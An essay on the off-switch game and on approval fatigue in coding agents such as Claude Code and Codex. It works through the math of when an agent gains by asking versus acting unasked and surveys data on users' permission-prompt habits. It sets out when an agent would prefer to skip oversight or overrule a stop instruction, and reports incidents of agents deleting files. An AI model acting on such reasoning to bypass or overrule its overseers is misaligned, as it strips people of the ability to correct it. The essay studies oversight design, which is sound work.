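# Approval fatigue and the assumption of a rational overseer in the off-switch game

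## What does the off-switch game assume about the human overseer?

The off-switch game is a simple mathematical model of an AI agent and a person who can stop it. The agent tries to do what is good for the person but is unsure what that is. It can go ahead with an action, propose the action to the person first, or switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *The Off-Switch Game* in response to a long-standing worry that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. They proved that an agent unsure of the person's wishes does best by leaving the decision to the person, provided the person decides well.

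People now face something close to this game at work when they use a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Each such request is a permission prompt. Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that sets in as a person answers many of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them. Auto-approval means that a setting, a rule or a second model lets an action run without a prompt. The overseer is the person who can approve or stop an action, here the user.

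In an incident that Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a project's code that programmers keep while they work on a change. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose the agent had asked first.

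### The rules and the incentive to ask

In the game, the agent can run the delete command without asking, show the command and wait for an answer, or stop itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write these moves as a, w(a) and s. Running the command is worth U to the user, which is positive if they wanted those branches deleted and negative if a colleague loses a week's work. Stopping is worth 0.

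| Agent's move | If the overseer would stop the action | If the overseer would approve it |
|---|---|---|
| a: act unasked | U | U |
| w(a): ask and wait | 0 | U |
| s: stop itself | 0 | 0 |

The agent and the user share these payoffs, so there is no conflict of interest between them. What the agent lacks is U. It has only a belief about U, a probability distribution over the values U might take. Write π(U) for the probability that the overseer approves an action worth U. The incentive to ask is then

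Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the agent's belief. The first term is the value of asking, since the action goes ahead with probability π(U) and otherwise yields nothing. The second is the best the agent can do alone: act if it expects U to be positive, stop if it doesn't.

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational overseer, who approves the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, so asking is never a mistake. Δ is strictly positive if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

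A rational overseer approves the action when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative, so asking is worth the average of the larger of U and 0. An agent that doesn't ask must choose between acting and stopping without knowing which case it is in. Suppose the agent gives 90% to the user wanting the branches deleted, worth 10, and 10% to the deletion destroying someone's work, worth −50. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the overseer vetoes the bad case. The difference, Δ, is 5, which is the expected harm that the veto prevents. If the agent would otherwise have stopped, Δ would be the expected benefit that approval makes possible. In general, Δ is the smaller of that expected harm and that expected benefit.

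An agent's confidence reduces its incentive to defer to the human but doesn't remove it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant's belief about U is spread evenly between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the belief runs from −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90% sure the user would like the hotel, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern for bell-shaped beliefs, where Δ rises with the agent's uncertainty and falls as the expected value of the action moves away from zero in either direction.

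Both papers connect this to the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at evidence before choosing, as long as getting the evidence doesn't itself reduce utility. The overseer's answer is evidence about the sign of U. Neth points out that the theorem doesn't match the game exactly, because an agent that only learned the answer could still overrule it, whereas an agent that plays w(a) is bound by it. This difference doesn't matter with a rational overseer, since the agent would never want to overrule a correct answer.

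The overseer's answer is informative because it varies with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an overseer who instead approves with a fixed probability p, whatever the action is worth. Asking is then worth p × E[U], which lies between the value of stopping and the value of acting, so it is never more than the better of the two. They compare being switched off by such an overseer to a lightning strike. In the branches example, if the overseer approves everything (p = 1), asking is worth 4, the same as acting without asking, and Δ drops from 5 to 0.

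### What a rational overseer has to be like

In Theorem 1, "rational" is only a condition on π, not a description of how a person comes to approve good actions and stop bad ones. An actual user meets this condition only if they know U, look at every request, do so without effort, and then decide by the sign of U. Later work has relaxed these four assumptions, mostly one at a time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) makes explicit the assumption that the human knows U. In its version of the game, a chance move sets U at the start, and only the human observes it. This is natural enough for a hotel, where U is mostly a matter of taste, but much less so for a shell command, whose value depends on both what the user wants and what the command will do. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026)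 separates these two factors. The human privately knows how much each outcome matters to her, the agent privately knows how likely its proposal is to bring about each outcome, and the value of the action combines both.

One of Tong's cases is a chief executive without technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite part of the login system, and has found that the rewrite would expose a timing bug that locks users out. The change is worth −840 with the bug and +430 without it. The executive can't inspect the code and puts the chance of a bug at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and approves the change. Her arithmetic is correct and she acts on the sign of her estimate, but U is actually −840 because the bug is real.

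Theorem 1 can fail for such a person no matter how careful she is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an agent that helps a user delete files. The user knows which of two operating systems is running, and the agent knows which of the two its code will work on. All four combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
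|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs the older code unasked and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Always asking is therefore a mistake here, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that the problem goes away if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, since the user can then safely make every decision. A permission prompt is meant to pass on that information, but it works only if the user reads and understands it.

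The off-switch game's order of play assumes that the overseer examines every request. After w(a), the human moves next and chooses knowing U, so the game has no branch in which a request arrives and nobody examines it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) adds such a branch. The agent chooses "play" or "ask" while the human chooses "trust" or "oversee", and the human's judgement decides whether the proposed action runs only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the other three combinations, the action runs. Rubber-stamping, or approving a request without examining it, is the combination of "ask" and "trust".

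The off-switch game also assumes that asking the overseer takes no time or effort. In the payoff table above, an action that the overseer approves is worth U, the same as if the agent had never asked. Garber and colleagues note this assumption and keep it in their own model. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, drop it. In their account, the person has to spend mental effort understanding and judging the proposal while the agent waits. They judge that a household robot would be so annoying as to be practically useless if it asked whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. They conclude that the best agent will sometimes act without asking, even when it is uncertain about U. Even a small burden can cancel the benefit of asking. In the second hotel example, the whole gain would disappear if reading the request reduced the payoff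 by more than 0.5.

Tong's model has two penalties, one that applies whenever the agent asks and another that applies only when the human actually oversees. I think this is closer to how approval prompts work, because a user who approves on reflex avoids the effort of judging but is still interrupted.

The last assumption concerns the decision itself. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a weaker condition called vigilance, under which the human stops the action whenever they expect it to turn out worse than stopping, given what they have seen and what the agent has told them. A vigilant overseer doesn't need to know U, but must act on a sensible estimate of it. Nayebi's agent waits for the human whether or not the human is vigilant, because its objective rewards waiting directly and ranks that reward above the task. But the proof that the human benefits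 on average requires vigilance, so an agent can have good reason to ask even when the user gains little from being asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also relax the assumption about the decision by letting the overseer make random errors, and find that enough noise can make Δ negative.

Reading takes time, so looking is not free for a hurried user, who therefore doesn't always look. Those two assumptions fail first, and knowledge of U fails as a result. The user in the branch example knows whether they want the shared copies deleted but has not noticed that the command deletes them. Their ability to decide by the sign of U may be intact, since they might well have refused had they read the line. The chief executive in Tong's example, by contrast, could study the prompt at length and still miss the bug. A clearer prompt might help her, but it would not help someone who doesn't read it.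 The agent's incentive, however, depends only on π, and π may be the same for both people, with approval nearly as likely whatever the value of U.

### Skipping a prompt and disabling the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the move a in the off-switch game as bypassing human oversight, and give disabling the off switch as one way to do so. Running a command without an approval prompt is another. The two have the same payoff, U, in a game that lasts a single round, but the difference between them matters a lot over a working day. Skipping one prompt removes one chance for the human to veto an action, while disabling the switch removes all the later chances as well.

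Real products separate approval from other controls on the agent. In Claude Code, the user can choose a mode in which file edits run without asking and still interrupt the agent with a key press, which Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts* lists as a separate control. The user can't change the mode by asking the agent in chat. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. By default, it blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface, which Anthropic classes as the agent changing its own permissions or oversight. OpenAI describes two layers of control in its coding agent Codex. The approval policy sets when the agent must ask, and the sandbox mode limits what it can technically do. A user can set the approval policy to "never" and leave the sandbox in place.

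Nayebi makes a similar separation in theory, with one term in the agent's objective for waiting and another that penalises any change in the expected chance that the off switch works. So in these tools, a negative Δ for a command is a reason to let it run without a prompt, but not by itself a reason to tamper with the interrupt key. The interrupt key is still little help against a deletion that finishes in under a second.

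In the game, the agent chooses between a and w(a), but in Claude Code and Codex the user's settings largely determine whether a prompt appears, and the agent has limited control over this. For such tools, Δ is most useful as a guide for whoever writes the settings.

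## How does an error-prone overseer change the incentive to ask?

An overseer can err by stopping a good action or by approving a bad one, and the two mistakes affect the agent's incentive to ask in different ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the subject with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. The car may have a fault, but a toddler is unlikely to recognise it, and the car already has little uncertainty about its task of driving safely to school. If the toddler presses the switch, it is probably for no good reason.

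### Noise that depends on the stakes

To model error, they use an overseer who is more likely to slip when little is at stake. This Boltzmann-rational overseer approves an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where β is the amount of noise. At β = 0 the overseer is rational. As β grows, the probability of approval approaches one half for every action, so a very noisy overseer in effect flips a coin. In between, the overseer rarely gets an action wrong if its value, positive or negative, is many times β.

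In the branches example, the deletion had a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50, so acting without asking was worth 4 on average. Noise changes the value of asking as follows.

| Noise β | Chance of approving the good deletion | Chance of approving the bad deletion | Value of asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.7% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
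| 50 | 55% | 27% | 3.6 | −0.4 |

At β = 10, almost all of the loss comes from the overseer refusing deletions that the user wanted. The overseer still stops the bad deletion more than 99% of the time, because allowing it would do so much harm. At β = 50, the agent does better by deleting the branches without asking.

### An agent that is certain

A rearranged form of Δ makes the effect of errors easier to see:

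Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] )

The first term compares asking with acting. Their outcomes differ only when the overseer vetoes the action, so the term measures the losses that vetoes prevent minus the gains they block. The second term compares asking with stopping and measures the value of the actions the overseer approves. Δ is the smaller of the two terms because asking has to beat both alternatives.

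Suppose the agent knows U exactly. If U is positive, the first term, −U(1 − π), is at most 0 and the second, Uπ, is at least 0, so Δ = −U(1 − π). If U is negative, the signs are reversed and Δ = Uπ. In both cases Δ is negative unless the overseer is certain to make the right decision, in which case it is 0. This is Corollary 1 of the paper: an agent that is certain of U has a reason to avoid asking unless the overseer is rational. For example, if the agent is sure that the deletion is worth 10 and the overseer approves such requests nine times in ten, Δ is −1.

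Equation 4 of the paper swaps these two cases. As printed, it would make Δ zero or more for every overseer, which contradicts the corollary. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, restates the result with the cases in the order derived here.

The corollary implies that such an agent never gains by asking. At best, it does as well as it would by deciding alone. The result depends only on what the overseer does at the one value of U that the agent believes in, so an agent that is sure an action is good loses nothing by asking an overseer who approves everything.

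*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) finds a similar tension when a person gives a robot direct orders. If the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want and acts on that can always do better than one that follows the orders literally. The paper therefore describes a trade-off between a robot's obedience and its value to its owner.

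### Uncertainty against noise

Most agents are neither certain nor clueless, and Theorem 2 covers the range between. It assumes that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The terms are:

- σ², the variance of the belief, which measures how unsure the agent is.
- E[π′], the slope of the approval probability, averaged over the belief. It measures how much likelier approval becomes as the action becomes more valuable.
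- |μ|, the distance of the action's expected value from zero, which is how strongly the agent leans towards acting or stopping.
- Pr(C), the probability of a correction, meaning that the overseer overrides the agent's best guess. If μ is positive, the agent's best guess is to act and a correction is a veto. If μ is negative, its best guess is to stop and a correction is an approval.

The first term is the benefit of asking that arises because corrections depend on U, and the second is the loss that asking would cause if they didn't.

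The proof uses the fact that, for a normally distributed U and a smooth function f, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Setting f = π shows that asking is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). If μ is negative, the alternative is to stop, which is worth 0, so Δ is the full value of asking. The same formula covers both cases because Pr(C) is 1 − E[π] when μ is positive and E[π] when μ is negative.

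Suppose an agent faces a Boltzmann overseer with β = 1 and expects its action to be worth 1. If the standard deviation of its estimate is also 1, the formula gives 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125, and the agent should act without asking. If the standard deviation is 3, the formula gives 0.991 − 0.387 = 0.604, and the agent should ask. The overseer overrides the agent more often in the second case (39% of the time, against 30%), but those overrides are more informative because many more of the actions are very good or very bad.

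For a Boltzmann overseer, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. It shrinks when β is large, because the overseer's answers then depend little on U, and when the overseer is very predictable, because π(1 − π) is close to zero when approval is nearly certain or nearly impossible. At μ = 0 the second term vanishes, so an agent with no leaning either way gains from asking even a very noisy overseer. The toddler's car is the opposite case, with little uncertainty and a very noisy overseer.

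Making the agent less sure of itself, which Theorem 2 seems to suggest as an easy remedy for a noisy overseer, can make the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this in a simulation in which each customer gives the agent a noisy estimate of what an action is worth. The designer can make the agent treat the estimate as less reliable than it is. This increases Δ, but the agent is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the actual quality of the evidence. If it is more uncertain than that, it asks more and achieves less, and its value falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

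### Errors of any pattern

A bell curve poorly describes work in which nearly every action is harmless and a few are disastrous. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and loses 500, while each of the others gains 1. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would imply that about 49% of actions are harmful.

Wängberg and colleagues drop both the bell curve and the Boltzmann policy because they consider them unrealistic for most purposes. Their overseer makes the right decision with some probability, which can differ between good actions and bad ones. Standard game theory assumes that players don't make mistakes, so they represent the overseer as a rational player whose goals vary. With probability p this player wants what the human wants, and otherwise it wants the exact opposite.

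That leaves four cases, since the action can be good or bad and the decision right or wrong. After a request, the action runs in only two of them: when the overseer rightly approves a good action and when they wrongly approve a bad one. The catch rate is the probability that the overseer stops an action that is in fact harmful. The false-veto rate is the probability that they stop one that is in fact fine. In these terms,

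value of asking = P(fine) × mean gain × (1 − false-veto rate) − P(harm) × mean loss × (1 − catch rate)

value of acting = P(fine) × mean gain − P(harm) × mean loss

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that asking beats acting if

P(harm) × mean loss × catch rate > P(fine) × mean gain × false-veto rate

Asking is better than acting when the harm that vetoes prevent exceeds the benefit lost to them. Harmful actions that the overseer approves don't affect this comparison, because they would have gone ahead even if the agent had not asked. An overseer who misses many harmful actions therefore makes asking less useful, but only vetoes of beneficial actions can make asking worse than acting.

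This derivation follows the proof of the paper's main theorem. The theorem's statement multiplies the harmful term by the probability of a right decision, but the proof correctly uses the probability of a wrong one. The corollary that compares acting with asking has a related error, and as printed it implies that acting is never better.

The formula underestimates the losses an overseer prevents if the overseer notices large harms more often than small ones. Suppose half of the harmful actions cause a loss of 1 and half cause a loss of 99, and the overseer catches all of the large ones and none of the small ones. The catch rate is 50% and the mean loss is 50, so the formula gives a prevented loss of 25 per harmful action, but the true figure is 49.5. For the formula to hold exactly, each rate has to be weighted by the size of the losses or gains involved.

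Asking must also be better than stopping, which is true when the value of asking in the first line above is positive. If the action has a positive expected value, acting is already better than stopping, so asking only has to be better than acting.

### Three overseers

In the example with 1 harmful action in 1,000, the expected value of an action is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499, so an agent deciding on its own would act. The table compares three idealised overseers. In its last column, the harmful action has a value of −2,000 instead of −500, which lowers the expected value to −1.001.

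| Overseer | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Δ if harm costs 500 | Δ if harm costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1.0 |

If one of 1,000 requests is for a harmful action that would lose 500, the rational overseer vetoes only that action and saves 500, or 0.5 per request. The coin-flipper has an even chance of stopping it, which saves 250 on average, but also refuses about half of the 999 good actions and so loses about 500, for a net loss of about 250. The overseer who approves everything saves and loses nothing, so the outcome is the same as if the agent had never asked.

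A random veto discards an action regardless of its value. When the proposed actions are good on average, each random veto loses an average of 0.499 in value, so the agent has a reason to avoid an overseer who makes them. If the overseer instead approves everything, the agent is indifferent between asking and acting without asking, and even a slight disadvantage to asking would make it prefer to act.

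Asking can be worthwhile even if the overseer isn't very accurate. With these numbers, the catch rate has to be at least about twice the false-veto rate. An overseer who catches 30% of harmful actions and refuses 10% of good ones gives a Δ of about 0.05.

A Boltzmann overseer passes this test easily. Δ stays positive until β reaches about 98, where the overseer refuses almost half of the good actions but still stops more than 99% of the harmful ones. No value of β produces the overseer who approves everything, because a Boltzmann overseer stops a harmful action at least half the time. Whether real users do the same is an empirical question.

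### When the action is bad on average

In the last column, the order of the two poor overseers reverses, and the coin-flipper becomes the better one. An agent on its own would now stop, so asking has to be better than doing nothing. If the overseer approves everything, 1,000 requests bring gains of 999 and a loss of 2,000. Asking is then exactly as bad as acting, so the agent prefers to stop. The coin-flipper halves the expected net loss. Nearly all of the coin-flipper's vetoes fall on good actions, but each of those gives up a gain of only 1, and the even chance of avoiding the loss of 2,000 outweighs them all.

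Both columns follow from the same formula. If the overseer approves with a fixed probability p, whatever the action is worth, Δ is −(1 − p) × E[U] when E[U] is positive and p × E[U] when it is negative. This matches Theorem 2 with the slope set to zero, which leaves only the loss from uninformed corrections. That loss comes from uninformed vetoes when the agent would otherwise act, and from uninformed approvals when it would otherwise stop.

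In the branches example, suppose the chance that the deletion destroys a colleague's work is 30% instead of 10%. Deleting the branches then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. The agent should still propose the deletion to an attentive user, who would block it if it were harmful, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the user approves everything, asking leads to the deletion and an expected loss of 8, so the agent should drop the proposal.

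### What the agent believes about the overseer

In all of these calculations, π is the agent's belief about how the overseer decides, and that belief may be wrong. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that an agent that believes its overseer is rational will keep asking even if the overseer makes mistakes. The danger is that the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from an approval. In the original branches example, the agent initially sees a 10% chance that the deletion is harmful. If it believes the user is rational, an approval reduces that estimate to zero. But if the user approves everything, the risk is still 10%, and the agent may carry its false confidence into later decisions.

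An agent with an accurate view of its overseer may still sometimes ignore an instruction to stop. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a person who wrongly says "stop" to 10% of good plans, and an agent that is free to decide whether to obey. Whether the agent gains by disobeying depends on the expected value of a vetoed action. Suppose harm is set at 500 and the overseer stops every harmful action and 10% of the good ones. A vetoed action is then worth about −4 on average, so the agent should obey. If the overseer instead decides by coin flip, a vetoed action is still worth 0.499 on average, and the agent would rather go ahead.

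The value of acting minus the value of asking equals the probability of a veto times the expected value of a vetoed action. An agent therefore prefers to act without asking exactly when it would want to overrule a veto, which is when that expected value is positive. This assumes that the agent has the right model of what the user values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that without one, deference can fail even with a sound overseer.

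The overseer's error rates also depend on what the agent asks about. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that people judge a long plan with many branches less reliably than a single action, so an agent that knows this has more reason to disregard their answers about long plans. The paper suggests asking only about steps small enough to judge easily. The number of requests then grows in proportion to the length of the task.

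## How do users answer permission prompts in practice?

A coding agent's logs show whether the user approved a request, but not whether the action would have done harm. They therefore give an approval rate, but not the catch rate or the false-veto rate, which Δ depends on. Most of the evidence on real users is approval rates, counts of the settings people choose, and surveys of what they say they do.

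### Approval rates in Claude Code

The approval rate that Anthropic put at 93% in March 2026 had risen to 97% by August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Refusals may have fallen because users became less attentive, or because the agent improved and proposed fewer things worth refusing. The group answering prompts also changed during those months, as some users moved to auto mode or turned prompts off. If those who left were mostly people who approved everything, their departure would have lowered the approval rate. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure and doesn't break them down by user or type of command, so it's hard to choose between the explanations.

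Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task and ask the user to approve it before work begins. Users reject 39% of these plans, which rules out the simplest explanation for the 97% approval rate, that users approve whatever appears on the screen.

The gap between 39% and 3% still doesn't measure attention, because even a perfectly attentive user would probably reject more plans than commands. A plan is written in prose and mostly concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone, while a shell command may be hard to interpret even for someone who reads it twice. Users can also reject a plan just to ask for a better one, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands are.

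### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and loses 500, while each of the others gains 1. A rational overseer would approve 99.9% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. The table adds two imaginary overseers who each approve 97%.

| Overseer | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Approval rate | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
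| Rational | 100% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| Careful but fussy | 100% | 2.9% | 97% | 0.47 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 97% | −0.015 |

The fussy overseer and the random overseer have the same approval rate, but the fussy one is nearly as useful as the rational overseer, while the random one is slightly worse than having no overseer. Unless more than 3% of requests were harmful, an approval rate of 97% would not prove that users let harmful actions through.

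The true share is probably lower than that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff use Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. The other 720 reached the sandbox boundary, where a user in manual mode would have had to answer a prompt. A second model answered in the user's place and refused 7 of them, about 1%. A user who always agreed with that model would have approved 99% of the requests. The model makes mistakes, so its refusals are only a rough guide to how many requests were harmful.

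Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly reports that 0.8% of nearly a million actions agents took through the company's API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, often with limited knowledge of the customer's system. A reversible action can still cause someone to lose a day's work.

Users also tend to complain about wasted effort or lost trust rather than danger. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes it found, the agent wasted the developer's effort or lost their trust but did no irreversible damage. The severity ratings are the least certain part of this analysis, because the model's ratings matched those of human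 experts only 64% of the time. But if refusals at prompts resemble these objections, many of the 3% are refusals of clumsy or unwanted work, and they don't show that users would also refuse a dangerous command.

Researchers can tell the fussy overseer from the random one only by using requests they know are harmful, which in practice they have to plant in an experiment.

### Prompts that users turn off

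An approval rate covers only the requests that still reach the user, and many users have turned off some or all prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are narrow, but others allow every command for an interpreter such as Python. Because an interpreter runs whatever script it receives, these rules allow almost any action. Anthropic reports figures of 5% for rules that permit any shell command and another 43% for interpreter rules, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who have written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who writes a rule allows almost any action, and in the second, about half do.

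Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes anyone who did so even once, so it doesn't measure how much now runs without a prompt. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative, because users in those sessions begin with no prompts to answer.

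The most common kind of approval option in production agents lets users approve an action and have their choice remembered, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Each time a user chooses it, the agent can take more actions without asking. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense shell script and offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a general command for editing files in place, rather than about that one edit.

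Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits among OpenAI's staff. A sizable minority of internal users allow every command that begins with "python", and one user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex that needs no approvals.

In the off-switch game, a user who writes a standing rule changes the agent's move from w(a) to a for every action the rule covers. This is harmless for a command the user would rightly approve every time, and it saves the interruption. A rule for Python is riskier because the user hasn't seen the scripts it will allow.

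Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which give some idea of what happens when nobody is checking. The reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covered 13 products. Of these reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused damage. The agents overwrote or deleted files, or leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully undone.

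The researchers then sorted the reports by cause, and some had more than one. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, the software that runs the model's commands to 218, and failures in the user's review to 105. Automatic approval, where the user lets the agent act without asking, played a part in 80 of those 105, and prompts that didn't make a command's effects clear played a part in 31. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

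These reports can't show how much safer a session is with prompts on, because people write to a forum when they lose their files but have little reason to write when they read a prompt and refuse it. The reports therefore leave out the accidents that prompts prevented and the sessions in bypass mode where nothing went wrong.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, found that people use full auto-approval in Claude Code more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn it on in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

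Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a user who approves everything automatically may still be overseeing the agent.

The company mentions some other explanations. Claude Code starts new users with manual approval, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Another difficulty is that the experienced users may have worked differently from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

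Interruptions also don't necessarily mean that users are catching harm. Anthropic lists the five most common reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In the other three, users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but preventing damage isn't one of the listed reasons. These users were watching at least some of the time, mostly to see whether the work was going well.

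*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial, independent check on Anthropic's findings. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The rate stayed stable over the months of the study, but the researchers didn't track individual users over time, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that users interrupt more as they gain experience. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic reported.

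Users objected to the agent's work afterwards far more often than they interrupted it. About 46% of their messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, and the rate was about the same when the agent had written nearly all of the code. Together with the 39% of plans that users reject, this suggests that people scrutinise the agent's plans and results more closely than the steps in between. That is reasonable for most programming work, because a user can send back bad code, but it doesn't help when a step deletes a branch or leaks a password.

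### Reviewers of agents' code

The best evidence on whether individuals become more approving over time comes from code review, not from permission prompts. Agents can submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and a human reviewer approves them, comments on them or sends them back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on the code-hosting site GitHub.

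Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the tenth of reviews where they had the least experience, and 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most. The increase looks smaller when each person's first half of reviews is compared with their second, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between those halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues tested three other explanations for the rise:

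- **Calendar time.** Approvals might have risen for everyone as the year went on. For 343 of the reviewers, the researchers estimated the effects of experience and date together. More experience went with more approval for 65% of them, while a later date did so for only 46%.
- **General leniency.** Reviewers might have become easier on all code. In the same projects, however, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' requests rose. By June, agents were about 10 points ahead.
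- **Size of change.** Agents might have started to submit smaller and easier changes, but the median size stayed flat.

The first of these controls is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer's experience can only grow as the date advances, and the median reviewer contributed just 17 reviews, which is little data for separating the effect of experience from that of date. The comparison with human-written code is more convincing, though it is between groups of reviews and doesn't follow the same reviewers across both kinds of code.

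None of the controls accounts for possible improvements in the agents' code. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Better code from the agents would raise their approvals but not those for humans, which is the pattern the study found.

Yu and colleagues argue for habituation, in which a response weakens with repetition, partly because reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines. These fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. They think that a reviewer who had simply come to trust the agent would still inspect its code as closely. But reviewers comment largely when they find something to criticise, so better code would reduce comments too. The median time between submission and review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which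 the researchers attribute to longer queues. Declining scrutiny is a plausible explanation, but the data would look much the same if reviewers had good reason to check less closely.

Reviewing a pull request is also quite different from answering a permission prompt. Reviewers see finished code and choose when to look at it, and even the most experienced approve less than half the time. The study is therefore better evidence that approval rates can gradually rise than of how high they get when a prompt interrupts someone's work.

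### Other vendors and browsing agents

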